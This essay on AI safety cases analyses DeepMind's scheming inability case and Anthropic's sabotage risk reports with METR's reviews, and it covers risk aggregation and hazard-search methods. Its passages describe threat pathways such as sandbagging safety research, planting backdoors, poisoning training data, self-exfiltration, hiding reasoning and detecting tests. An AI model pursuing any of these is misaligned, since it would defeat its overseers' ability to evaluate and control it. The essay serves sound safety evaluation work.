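The system module is the most useful one for a broad claim. Its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside the conditions its designers intended. To support this claim, the team identifies hazards, derives safety requirements from them, and shows that the system meets those requirements. In the diagram, a marker at the list of hazards points to a separate argument about how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list. The side-claim that the list is complete therefore appears in the diagram and has its own evidence.

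One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. It could miss a fire, so it has to identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate them to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of a fire's start. A less obvious hazard is a false alarm, which may send firefighters away from a real fire, so the system also has to produce no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Even an excellent argument about missed fires would not be enough to show that the system was safe.

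A hazard can also guide how a model is trained. In 35% of cases, an AI that recommended treatment for sepsis suggested a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the training to penalise such jumps, and the rate fell to 8%. Starting with the hazard led to this improvement, but a complete safety case would still have to explain why more than twice the clinicians' rate was acceptable.

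For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues rework Clymer and colleagues' scheme into an argument that examines a model's capabilities one at a time. They are less comfortable separating a model from its setting. A novice who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs hostile intent and materials, so in their view the model alone can't produce the harm. But they accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. An argument for a broad claim probably has to consider the model both on its own and in its setting. The misuse branch should hold even if someone steals the model, but assessing the mistakes branch requires knowing what the model is connected to.

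The BIG argument is still a template to be filled in, and the paper presenting it calls for case studies on actual AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which draws on a review of 112 studies, supplies reusable types of claim, argument and evidence. An author can use these to assemble one chain for misuse, another for the system's design and so on, and then join the chains. The paper regards a complete list of hazards as infeasible for AI because developers discover new capabilities only after training, so its patterns rely on claims limited to a stated context and on continued testing. The framework therefore helps with the third step of the construction but gives less support for the fourth.

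The paper's own case study shows how easily an argument can fall short of its top-level claim. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o. The top-level claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one on relevant metrics, and the study defines risk across nine dimensions, including security, privacy and fairness. However, the figures it relies on measure consistency. Across 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, against a limit of 5%. Two reviewers with the same bias could agree on every bid, so the result supports a claim about reliability in the sense of consistency, but gives very little support to claims about fairness or safety.

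### A sum in which every block passes

Suppose a developer builds the extended tree and claims that the probability of severe harm is below 1%. The figures in this table are illustrative upper limits.

| Pathway | Probability of severe harm |
|---|---|
| Scheming and other misalignment | 0.1% |
| Misuse | 0.5% |
| Mistakes | 0.3% |
| Combinations | 0.2% |
| Pathways nobody has listed | 0.5% |
| **Upper bound on the total** | **1.6%** |

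The argument as a whole supports only "at most 1.6%". A reviewer who compared each block with the headline separately would miss this, because every row is well below 1%. Even if the developer eliminated misuse, the bound would only fall to 1.1%.

The headline could still be true. Adding the figures gives an upper bound even if the pathways are related, because any overlap makes the true total smaller. If the limits were exact and the pathways independent, the total would be 1.59%. If all the smaller risks arose only in cases that the largest one already covered, it would be 0.5%. Clymer and colleagues give an exact rule for combining two risks, P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)][1 − P(B)], but developers will rarely know the probability of one risk given that the other has not happened. Addition doesn't require that probability, although each figure must already allow for the other pathways,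 as the example of the disabled monitoring showed.

RobotCorp's inventors avoided this problem by starting with the total and dividing it among the branches, which gave each team a stricter limit than the overall one. *A Structured Approach* similarly recommends declaring in advance the rule for combining figures, and checking how the figures are correlated. Otherwise, a developer who disliked a result of 1.6% could decide afterwards to report only the largest row.

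The row for unlisted pathways is the weakest because it isn't based on any test. Leaving it out would lower the bound to 1.1%, but that would assume the unlisted pathways carry no risk.

### The costs of a complete argument

The most obvious drawback of extending the argument is its size. DeepMind's reviewers spent about four person-months on one round of review of a case that covers only scheming. If each of the five branches took as long, one round would take 20 person-months, not counting the side-claims. The reviewers note that developers are under pressure to release quickly, and they leave open whether a faster review is possible. A developer could reuse some blocks from one model to the next, but would have to check each time that they still applied.

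A larger argument also gives a reviewer more to doubt. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five branches and both side-claims, and those doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only about 70% confident that all seven are true. The reviewer could still be 95% confident in a narrower claim that rested on only one branch.

Weak blocks are easy to miss among strong ones. In the illustrative table, 0.1% might come from months of testing and 0.3% from a meeting, yet the two figures look equally reliable. A detailed, careful section on scheming may also make a reader trust a weak section on mistakes. Authors can reduce the problem by stating beside each figure how good its evidence is, including how recent, independent and representative it is. *A Structured Approach* found that many safety cases don't do this.

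Clymer and colleagues also suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and others have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that a risk case would be useless as an addition to a safety case, since the experts writing it would have good reason to look for the weakest block and for any pathway missing from the tree.

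The branches also need different kinds of evidence, often from people who don't usually work together:

| Branch | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Tests of stealth and situational awareness, and studies of the model's internal workings |
| Other misalignment | Tests for reward hacking, and logs from real use |
| Misuse | Trials of how much the model helps people with harmful tasks, and attempts to break its safeguards |
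| Mistakes | Incident records, audits of permissions, and drills in reversing a bad update |
| Combinations | Exercises in which a red team controls both the user and the model |

Good results in one row can't make up for missing results in another, and a company that is strong in AI research may have little evidence about mistakes. Goal Structuring Notation has a symbol for an undeveloped branch, so a developer can at least publish the whole tree and show which parts are missing, but the broad claim remains unsupported until someone fills in those parts.

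## Stating the remaining risk instead of asserting impossibility

Even a developer who fills in every branch of the argument will have some risk left. In the worked example, the total risk could still be as high as 1.6%, even though every pathway had its own limit. The claim "could not cause severe harm" omits this remaining risk. A developer can instead state how much remains, as a number or in words such as "very low". Anthropic has published several assessments of this kind since October 2025, and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them.

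### Why some risk always remains

Even a convincing safety argument might be wrong. Let *c* be the probability that the argument is right, *p* the probability of harm if it is right, and *q* the probability of harm if it is wrong. The total probability of harm is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

If an inability argument is right, the model can't do the harm, so *p* is zero. But suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of the argument and thinks there is a 2% chance of severe harm if it is wrong. The remaining risk is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. An author who writes that the model "could not" do the harm reports only *p* and omits this 0.2% risk.

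The developer can also use the formula to decide what to do next. Since *p* is already zero, the developer can reduce the risk only by checking the argument's weakest steps to raise *c*, or by adding a safeguard that would still work if the argument failed, to lower *q*. A developer who believed the flat claim of impossibility would see no reason to do either.

A claim that states how much risk remains is also easier to revise when new evidence counts against it. One credible counterexample refutes a claim that harm "could not" happen, so whoever made the claim has a motive to explain the counterexample away. Someone who called the risk "very low" can accept the counterexample and raise the estimate.

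Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities both in the claim, such as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000, and in the assessment of confidence. To assess confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby let an author assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these probabilities up the tree into a figure for the top-level claim. They do this only if the case is already logically sound, so a high figure can't make up for a missing pathway.

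Some doubts remain after investigation. An author can set aside negligible ones, and can also accept a doubt as unavoidable if the case records that judgement. The statement of remaining risk therefore comes at the end of a complete argument and doesn't replace any part of it.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, commits the company to writing an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passes a capability threshold. The case must identify the most important risks and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. No Anthropic model had reached the threshold by October 2025, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, mainly about Claude Opus 4. They knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer.

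They concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk, which they called "sabotage risk", that misaligned actions by the model itself would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level, when they had only estimated it. A risk report makes a weaker claim than a safety case and leaves someone else to decide whether "very low" is low enough.

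The scope is much clearer than in DeepMind's headline. The claim specifies a mechanism (the model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions) and a severity (catastrophe). It doesn't cover hallucination, politically biased content or help for novices who want to make biological weapons. Anthropic (2025) also excludes harm driven by human intent. It leaves out two common faults that are misaligned in a loose sense: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem.

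Within that scope, the pilot covers nine pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular safety projects. It could help future misaligned models by planting backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could leak information that damages its developer, copy itself to outside computers, or set up an unauthorised deployment inside the company. Outside Anthropic, it could sabotage research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments.

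Three general claims count against all nine pathways: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning when it takes on complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The first two are about inability and the third is about the model's aims, so the case, unlike DeepMind's, doesn't depend on a single kind of argument. Bowman and colleagues didn't think the three claims were enough, and they also assessed each pathway separately.

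The pilot also applies its assessment to later models within a stated range. This saves writing a new report for every small update, but it broadens the claim to cover models that didn't exist when the evidence was collected. Someone has to check that each new model is within the range.

### What METR accepted and disputed

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had far better access than DeepMind's reviewers, who relied almost entirely on published documents. METR received a draft on 20 August, saw the text that Anthropic later removed from the public version, and was given more unpublished evidence on request. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers, though it had hoped to interview more.

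| Claim in the pilot | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Agrees, with significant but non-critical issues |
| Each of the nine pathways contributes little | Agrees, but finds a gap in the evidence for two |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agrees |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agrees |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agrees |
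| Risk is also low for later models within the stated range | Agrees |

METR's main dispute was partly about the scope of the claim about hidden reasoning. The claim covers "complex" tasks, but METR thought Anthropic had not specified how complex, and had then used the claim to rule out concealment that might be quite simple. For example, a model might have learned in training not to mention bad goals, without working out a plan to hide them. METR suggested stating the claim in terms of task length. As with DeepMind's diagram, the claim was used to support more than its own support justified, though here the problem was in a subclaim.

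METR had two other significant objections. It thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions required for two pathways, targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoned training data. If those actions were simple, a finding that Opus 4 was bad at complex tasks would provide little reassurance.

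METR wrote that its disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion, but it still agreed overall because of the model's limited capabilities and experience with earlier models. This is reasonable for Opus 4, but the same reasons will be less reassuring for a more capable model.

The review also changed the pilot. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the final version are new, so Anthropic may have resolved more than the difference between the counts. The most important correction concerned Anthropic's initial statement to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might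 not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafting and reviews also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic could review the text before publication, but METR reports that the company changed nothing. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a second review. Both reviewers agreed with the assessed level of risk but criticised some of the arguments for it.

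### The same grade for a stronger model

In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again limited to harm that comes largely from the model's own actions rather than from human intent. METR (2026) counts four general claims instead of three, and only eight pathways, because the list no longer includes leaks that damage the developer.

METR reviewed both the February text and a revision from 3 March. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", which is almost the same as the verdict on Opus 4. But it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It again doubted the alignment tests, partly because they had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, which suggested there might be more misbehaviour they had missed.

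METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was useful to METR in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model, and someone deciding whether to release the next model can't count on it either. A few weeks without a major incident are also better evidence against frequent misbehaviour than against rare, deliberate sabotage whose effects might take months to appear.

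### Eight numbered claims

Anthropic has since moved from reports on single models to reports on the whole company. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section assesses Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Seven of them have a grade:

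| Subject of the claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | "Unlikely" |
| Expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about | "Low" |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations | "Very unlikely" |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts | "Low" |
| Anthropic mitigates catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" |
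| Anthropic mitigates catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment across most situations | "Somewhat likely" |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | "Low" |

The remaining claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and its heading has no grade.

Separate grades let a reader see what the conclusion depends on, which a single "could not" at the top of the tree would have hidden. Anthropic thinks it would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were secretly misaligned across most situations. Its low overall risk estimate therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

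The report also lists its limitations separately from the items under the heading "Considerations outside the scope of this section". The limitations are reasons the grades might be wrong, such as the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or that their abilities change suddenly with scale. Separate lists help readers distinguish doubt about a grade from limits on what the grade covers.

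Anthropic raised its overall grade for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its grade for less novel chemical and biological threats also got worse after it discovered a past gap in its safeguards, according to a post on the blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If a safety claim says "could not", its author can't revise it by degrees like this and would have to abandon it.

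Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report from outside Anthropic in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Agreement on a risk level may also leave the practical question open. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

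### Very low risk of what?

Stating how much risk remains does not fix a claim whose scope is too broad. If DeepMind changed its headline claim to "The risk that the model causes severe harm is very low", the reviewers could raise the same objection, because the argument would still cover only scheming.

A claim that states the remaining risk can still be read too broadly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could take the original wording to cover much more than Anthropic meant, so three days later the company changed a few words in two sections to clarify that some of its statements concerned only alignment failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". Anthropic recorded the correction in a public changelog.

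A claim can also lose its scope when other people repeat it. Axios opened its article on the August report by saying that, according to Anthropic, the risks of the most serious harms from its models were still low. The article later discussed misalignment specifically, but someone who read only the opening would learn the risk level without learning which pathway to harm it applied to.

Graded claims are also hard to add up. METR accepted that a low contribution from each of the nine pathways in the pilot indicated low sabotage risk overall. That may well be right, but nobody can check it without knowing what probability "low" stands for. If it meant at most 0.1% for each pathway, the total would be at most 0.9%, but if it meant at most 1%, the total could be as high as 9%, which few people would call a low risk of catastrophe.

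### Whether the words mean the same to everyone

METR's 2025 expert review of the pilot uses "low" and "very low" almost interchangeably, though a change from one grade to the other made the news in August 2026. In the review's summary, METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low". In the main assessment, it agrees that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 is "very low", but shortly afterwards gives the key conclusion as "low" risk.

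Even with one set of evidence, the choice between risk levels can be close. Anthropic noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Other fields have tried to make words like "unlikely" less ambiguous by defining them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. That scale is sensible for rainfall, but a reader would be alarmed to learn that "very unlikely" catastrophic misalignment could have a 10% chance of happening.

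The differences grow when an argument multiplies one grade by another. In the August claims, Anthropic considers unknown misalignment across most situations very unlikely to exist and somewhat likely to be mitigated if it does. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 70%, and another 10% and 55%. If such misalignment would always lead to an attempt at catastrophe, the first reader gets a remaining risk of 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. The second gets 10% × 45%, or 4.5%, which is 15 times as high.

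A developer could avoid this by publishing numbers, but a number such as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 can suggest precision that nobody has. A range is probably better, such as "very low, by which we mean between 0.01% and 1% over the next year". It is wide enough to reflect the developer's uncertainty but specific enough that a reviewer who thinks the risk is 3% can disagree. Comparisons also help. "Higher than for previous models" is informative even to a reader who doesn't know what "very low" means, provided the same people judged both models by the same standard.

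### The case against safety cases

Some critics think it is misguided to argue that a system is safe, however the claim is worded. Nancy Leveson thinks analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, because trying to show that it is safe invites confirmation bias. They would then spend more time looking for hazards, which engineers can remove, and less time defending an existing design.

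Replacing "could not" with "very low" doesn't solve this problem, because an analyst can collect favourable evidence just as selectively for either claim. If anything, the softer claim is easier to reach, because a vague grade can stay the same despite an unfavourable result. For example, METR's confidence in the pilot's conclusion fell slightly, but the grade it endorsed didn't change.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good method already includes the search Leveson wants. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to look for defeaters, and DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. METR's questions about the pilot exposed a false assumption that Anthropic had missed. But outsiders did much of this work in the DeepMind and Anthropic cases, so the reply is most convincing when someone other than the author does the search.

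Leveson's approach also has a gap. If analysts try to show that a system is unsafe and fail, the developer still has to decide whether the system is safe or the analysts didn't look hard enough. Deciding this requires arguing that the search was thorough and estimating what it might have missed, which is a large part of a safety case.

Other sceptics accept that a strong safety case would be valuable but doubt that AI companies will produce one for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. One AI safety researcher sets the threshold at a total existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) of about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If such AI arrives within four years, the researcher thinks the chance that companies meet this threshold is below 20%.

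The argument has two main parts. First, the developer would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, which this researcher thinks no AI company is likely to manage in time. Second, it would have to rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence were favourable, which the researcher considers about 15% likely, the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. To reach 0.25%, the developer would need to cut the remaining risk by a factor of 12, perhaps with safeguards that work even against a schemer. The researcher thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that safeguards can't feasibly achieve even a tenfold cut without intolerable drawbacks.

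These are one person's guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. But the reasoning shows why a graded claim can be honest without being reassuring. A developer might correctly believe that its model has an 80% chance of being safe without having an argument that would make an informed reader almost certain of it.

The sceptics also doubt that a company would stop if it could not make its case. Gathering the evidence might take years, and a company that paused alone for that long would lose its place at the frontier. Some sceptics don't even want the more careful companies to pause, because less careful ones would carry on.

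This argument against relying on high-assurance safety cases also supports stating the remaining risk. If a company is going to deploy a system anyway, an honest risk estimate of 5% is more useful to everyone else than an unfinished attempt to prove that the risk is below 0.25%. Sceptics of these safety cases often recommend risk analysis for that reason. Like Leveson, they also worry that writing a safety case puts researchers in the habit of arguing that a model is safe.

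The weakness of a risk report is that it doesn't require the company to act. Anthropic raised its misalignment grade in August. Axios reports that the company had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. That may have been the right decision, but a company that only reports its level of risk can go from "very low" to "low" and then to "moderate" without breaking any promise, whereas a safety case at least has to meet a standard.

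Risk reports may still be useful for what they disclose. The commentator thezvi was sceptical of them at first but came to welcome them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

Specialists disagree about how much priority safety cases deserve. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He believes companies could write comprehensive cases for current systems but that publishing them is more work than it's worth, and he prefers risk reports for the near term. Others think the field spends too much effort on plans that companies would adopt only under strong political pressure. Another expert thinks safety cases probably should be a large focus, because a company that wants to deploy a potentially dangerous system should have to give the public an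 argument for deploying it.

Clymer is also more optimistic than the sceptics about what an argument could achieve. He thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers might be more than 95% confident that a superintelligent system was safe. But the remaining doubt could be as high as 5%, which is 20 times the sceptic's limit of 0.25%, so even that result might not amount to a high-assurance case.

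## Whether the pathways to severe harm can be listed completely

If a developer is 95% sure that a system is safe, part of the remaining 5% of doubt is the chance of harm by a pathway that nobody has considered. How much this matters depends on the top-level claim. A developer who narrows the claim to scheming needs a complete list only of the ways the model could scheme. Keeping the broad claim and extending the argument requires a list of every way the model could cause severe harm. If nobody can make that list, the broad claim always depends partly on unexamined pathways, however good the other branches are. A developer who instead states the remaining risk has to include an estimate for those pathways.

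An author can always make a list of pathways formally complete by adding a branch for "everything else", so the dispute is about whether people can find the specific pathways within each branch.

### A hazard search on a water pipe

Engineers have methods for finding hazards that don't depend on someone happening to think of them. One of the best known is HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. Suppose a pipe feeds cold water into a tank to stop a chemical mixture from overheating. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff would work through the following steps:

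1. Pick one part of the plant, here the pipe, and write down what it should do, such as deliver 50 litres of water a minute at under 20°C.
2. List the quantities that matter: flow, temperature, pressure and composition.
3. Combine each quantity with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". Each combination that makes sense is a possible deviation from the design.
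4. For each deviation, write down what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.
5. Assign someone to fix any weak safeguard, then move on to the next part of the plant.

Part of the result might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump fails, or someone leaves a valve closed | The mixture overheats | Temperature alarm and backup pump |
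| Less flow | Scale builds up in the pipe | The mixture warms slowly | Flow meter |
| Reverse flow | Pressure drops in the water supply | Chemicals enter the water supply | One-way valve |
| Higher temperature | The water chiller breaks down | The water cools the mixture too little | Thermometer on the pipe |

A designer thinking about cooling would probably have considered a failed pump anyway. Reverse flow is easier to miss because it endangers people who drink the water and has nothing to do with overheating. The guide word makes the team consider it.

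Six guide words and four quantities give 24 combinations for this pipe, and the HAZOP team can check that it has discussed all of them. It has no similar way to check that it has thought of every cause, or that nothing outside the drawing, such as a fire next door, poses a danger.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods, each of which searches in a particular direction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study applied both on a large scale in 1975. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward through what each safety system might do next. Using both is a useful check because one may reveal a route that the other missed.

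### Boundaries, surroundings and accident records

Three things make an engineer's list of pathways to severe harm believable. First, the system has boundaries, so drawings can show every pipe and what it connects to. Second, the operators know the environment, including which chemicals are on site and how cold the winters get. Third, the team can compare its list with a record of accidents at similar plants. Even with all three, the list may be incomplete. The developers of the Boeing 737's flight-control software had all three and didn't deal with a fault in a single sensor.

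A general-purpose AI model lacks most of this. Jackson and colleagues argue that the classical methods assume people can identify most failures in advance. They think this assumption is a poor fit for systems with opaque reasoning, open-ended surroundings and fast-growing abilities. A HAZOP team could treat the model's output as the "flow" and usefully ask what would happen if the model wrote something other than the intended text, but the possible deviations include nearly everything anyone could write.

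The model's surroundings also keep changing as users find new tasks for it and attackers and defenders adapt to each other. The accident record is the hardest to replace. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes developers most want to prevent haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented.

A developer can restore some of the missing boundaries by limiting the deployment. If an agent has no internet access and can edit only one codebase, its direct actions form a manageable list, even though its possible reasoning does not. However, the agent can still write to people, who can do things that it can't. Even so, a fairly complete list seems much more realistic for a restricted deployment than for a model that anyone can use for anything. But people want general-purpose models largely for their many uses, so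 developers have a commercial reason to avoid tight limits.

### The pathways that DeepMind's reviewers found

DeepMind's argument was meant to avoid the need for a list. If every pathway to severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, an author who shows that a model lacks one of them doesn't need to know what the pathways are. The argument fails if even one pathway requires neither ability.

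The reviewers went looking for one. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind described its three sabotage threats informally, gave no sign of having followed a recognised hazard-analysis method, and offered no argument that the list was complete. The reviewers brainstormed pathways of their own and developed four classes:

| | A misaligned model does it on purpose | Nobody intends it |
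|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards weaken, and a later model does the harm** | The model undermines safety systems | Organisational drift, as staff rely on AI more and understand its work less |
| **The model causes the harm directly** | The model acts on its own | Human error, such as giving the model excessive permissions |

Neither class in the right-hand column requires stealth or situational awareness. For organisational drift, the reviewers think a model strictly needs only the ability to act autonomously, which developers are deliberately building. A team first gives the model low-risk chores. The model does them well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less, until nobody understands the work well enough to notice a fault. The reviewers consider this "highly plausible" without strong oversight, even if the model is perfectly aligned. In their examples of human error, the model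 needs only technical skill and sometimes the ability to plan.

If these two classes are realistic, they refute the broad claim's premise, but they don't count against a claim about scheming. One of the other classes does, in which a misaligned model sets out to weaken safety systems. The reviewers think such a model would probably need situational awareness but generally not stealth, because AI produces more work than people could reliably check. If so, even scheming doesn't always require both abilities. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this class as only low to moderate, though rising.

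All of this is the judgement of a small team that had no inside knowledge of DeepMind's oversight. They didn't demonstrate any of the pathways on a real system. Their list is also incomplete, since they add several topics that need more work, such as mass surveillance.

Still, mistakes of this general kind happen at AI companies, and they can happen without a model deceiving anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safeguards against helping with biological weapons failed to run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

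The reviewers' findings support both sides of the dispute about completeness. DeepMind's list was too short to support its headline claim, but the missing entries were familiar hazards. A safety engineer would normally put human error near the top of any list, so a more systematic search would probably have found it. The review provides much less evidence about whether there are pathways neither team would have thought of.

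### Faster research before full automation

An author can also list a danger but overlook a milder version of it that arrives sooner. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

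If AI did 80% of the work on a research project almost instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, the project would go about five times as fast without being fully automated. So showing that a model can't replace researchers doesn't rule out the danger that AI progress outruns everyone's ability to manage it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, which included a small staff survey that METR considered weak. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This later evidence is mostly about whether the model can do the research itself, so it is less reassuring about whether the model could partly speed up that research.

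METR's second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, took Anthropic's planned revisions to the report into account. It drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence but keeps the objection about acceleration. Correcting a miscounted survey answer is easier than adding a pathway, which may require new evidence and a new argument. Anthropic's August report does count a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a possible early warning.

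### Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient

Many safety arguments depend on a complete list without saying so. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes the assumption explicit in the seventh of its numbered claims, "threat modeling is sufficient". The report divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it covers into three parts:

- harm through eight listed pathways, from misalignment that nobody put there on purpose;
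- harm from the same kind of misalignment through any other pathway;
- harm from misalignment that someone engineered.

The three parts add up to the total by definition. The seventh claim is that the second part, the harm from unlisted pathways, is low. Stating this claim is better than leaving unlisted pathways out of the argument, because a reviewer can see the assumption and challenge it.

The claim has less support. Anthropic essentially argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each, it argues that the pathway is unlikely or that the company would detect the problem and prevent the harm.

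The search behind the list was extensive. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on the pilot report, with information from hundreds of people. But it calls the pilot's nine pathways "representative", which suggests they are a sample of the dangers. The August list includes eight of those nine. Even if the list is a good sample, Anthropic would need a further argument to show that it is sufficient.

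The commentator thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but doesn't accept that ruling out the eight pathways rules out all others. The objection borrows from machine learning, where researchers test a model on "held-out" data not used to build it, because good results on familiar data might not carry over to new data. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, their success against those pathways is weak evidence that they would work against one not on the list.

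Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are general. For example, monitoring for deception might catch a kind of deceptive plan that nobody had listed. This is a plausible claim about the safeguards, but Anthropic would have to test it on pathways the safeguards' designers hadn't seen.

Even if the seventh claim is true, it covers only misalignment. As thezvi points out, the threat model focuses on intentional harm and excludes "honest mistakes", so it leaves out much of what DeepMind's reviewers found. That is a legitimate choice for a section about misalignment, but a reader can't treat the eight pathways as a complete list of the ways Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe.

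### Where the methods stand

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused mainly on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. They concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because any analysis has to pick a small subset of scenarios.

A safety claim needs an upper bound on risk. An analyst who finds a 1% risk from the listed scenarios has shown that the total is at least about 1%, but a developer needs to show that it is at most some acceptable figure. A lower bound is enough for some other purposes, such as identifying the most dangerous of the pathways studied or judging which of two safeguards does more good.

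The workshop paper also reports that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where experts have detailed catalogues of attackers' techniques, and good coverage is harder still to achieve for loss of control, which has no historical examples. The paper lists methods for assessing coverage as a research priority, so as of September 2026 the field has no accepted way to tell how much a list leaves out.

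A common approach is to choose representative scenarios and estimate the risk of each in detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concedes that its selection method could favour scenarios that have been common in the past. It gives the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm. The attacker, the target and the method would all be new, so studying familiar scenarios in more depth wouldn't reveal this one.

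Another approach, by Wisakanto and colleagues, is closer to HAZOP. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of the world it could affect. They consider how these could combine, and they trace pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm. They also ask how incompetence, as well as competence, could cause harm. Asking about incompetence might have led DeepMind to consider ordinary mistakes.

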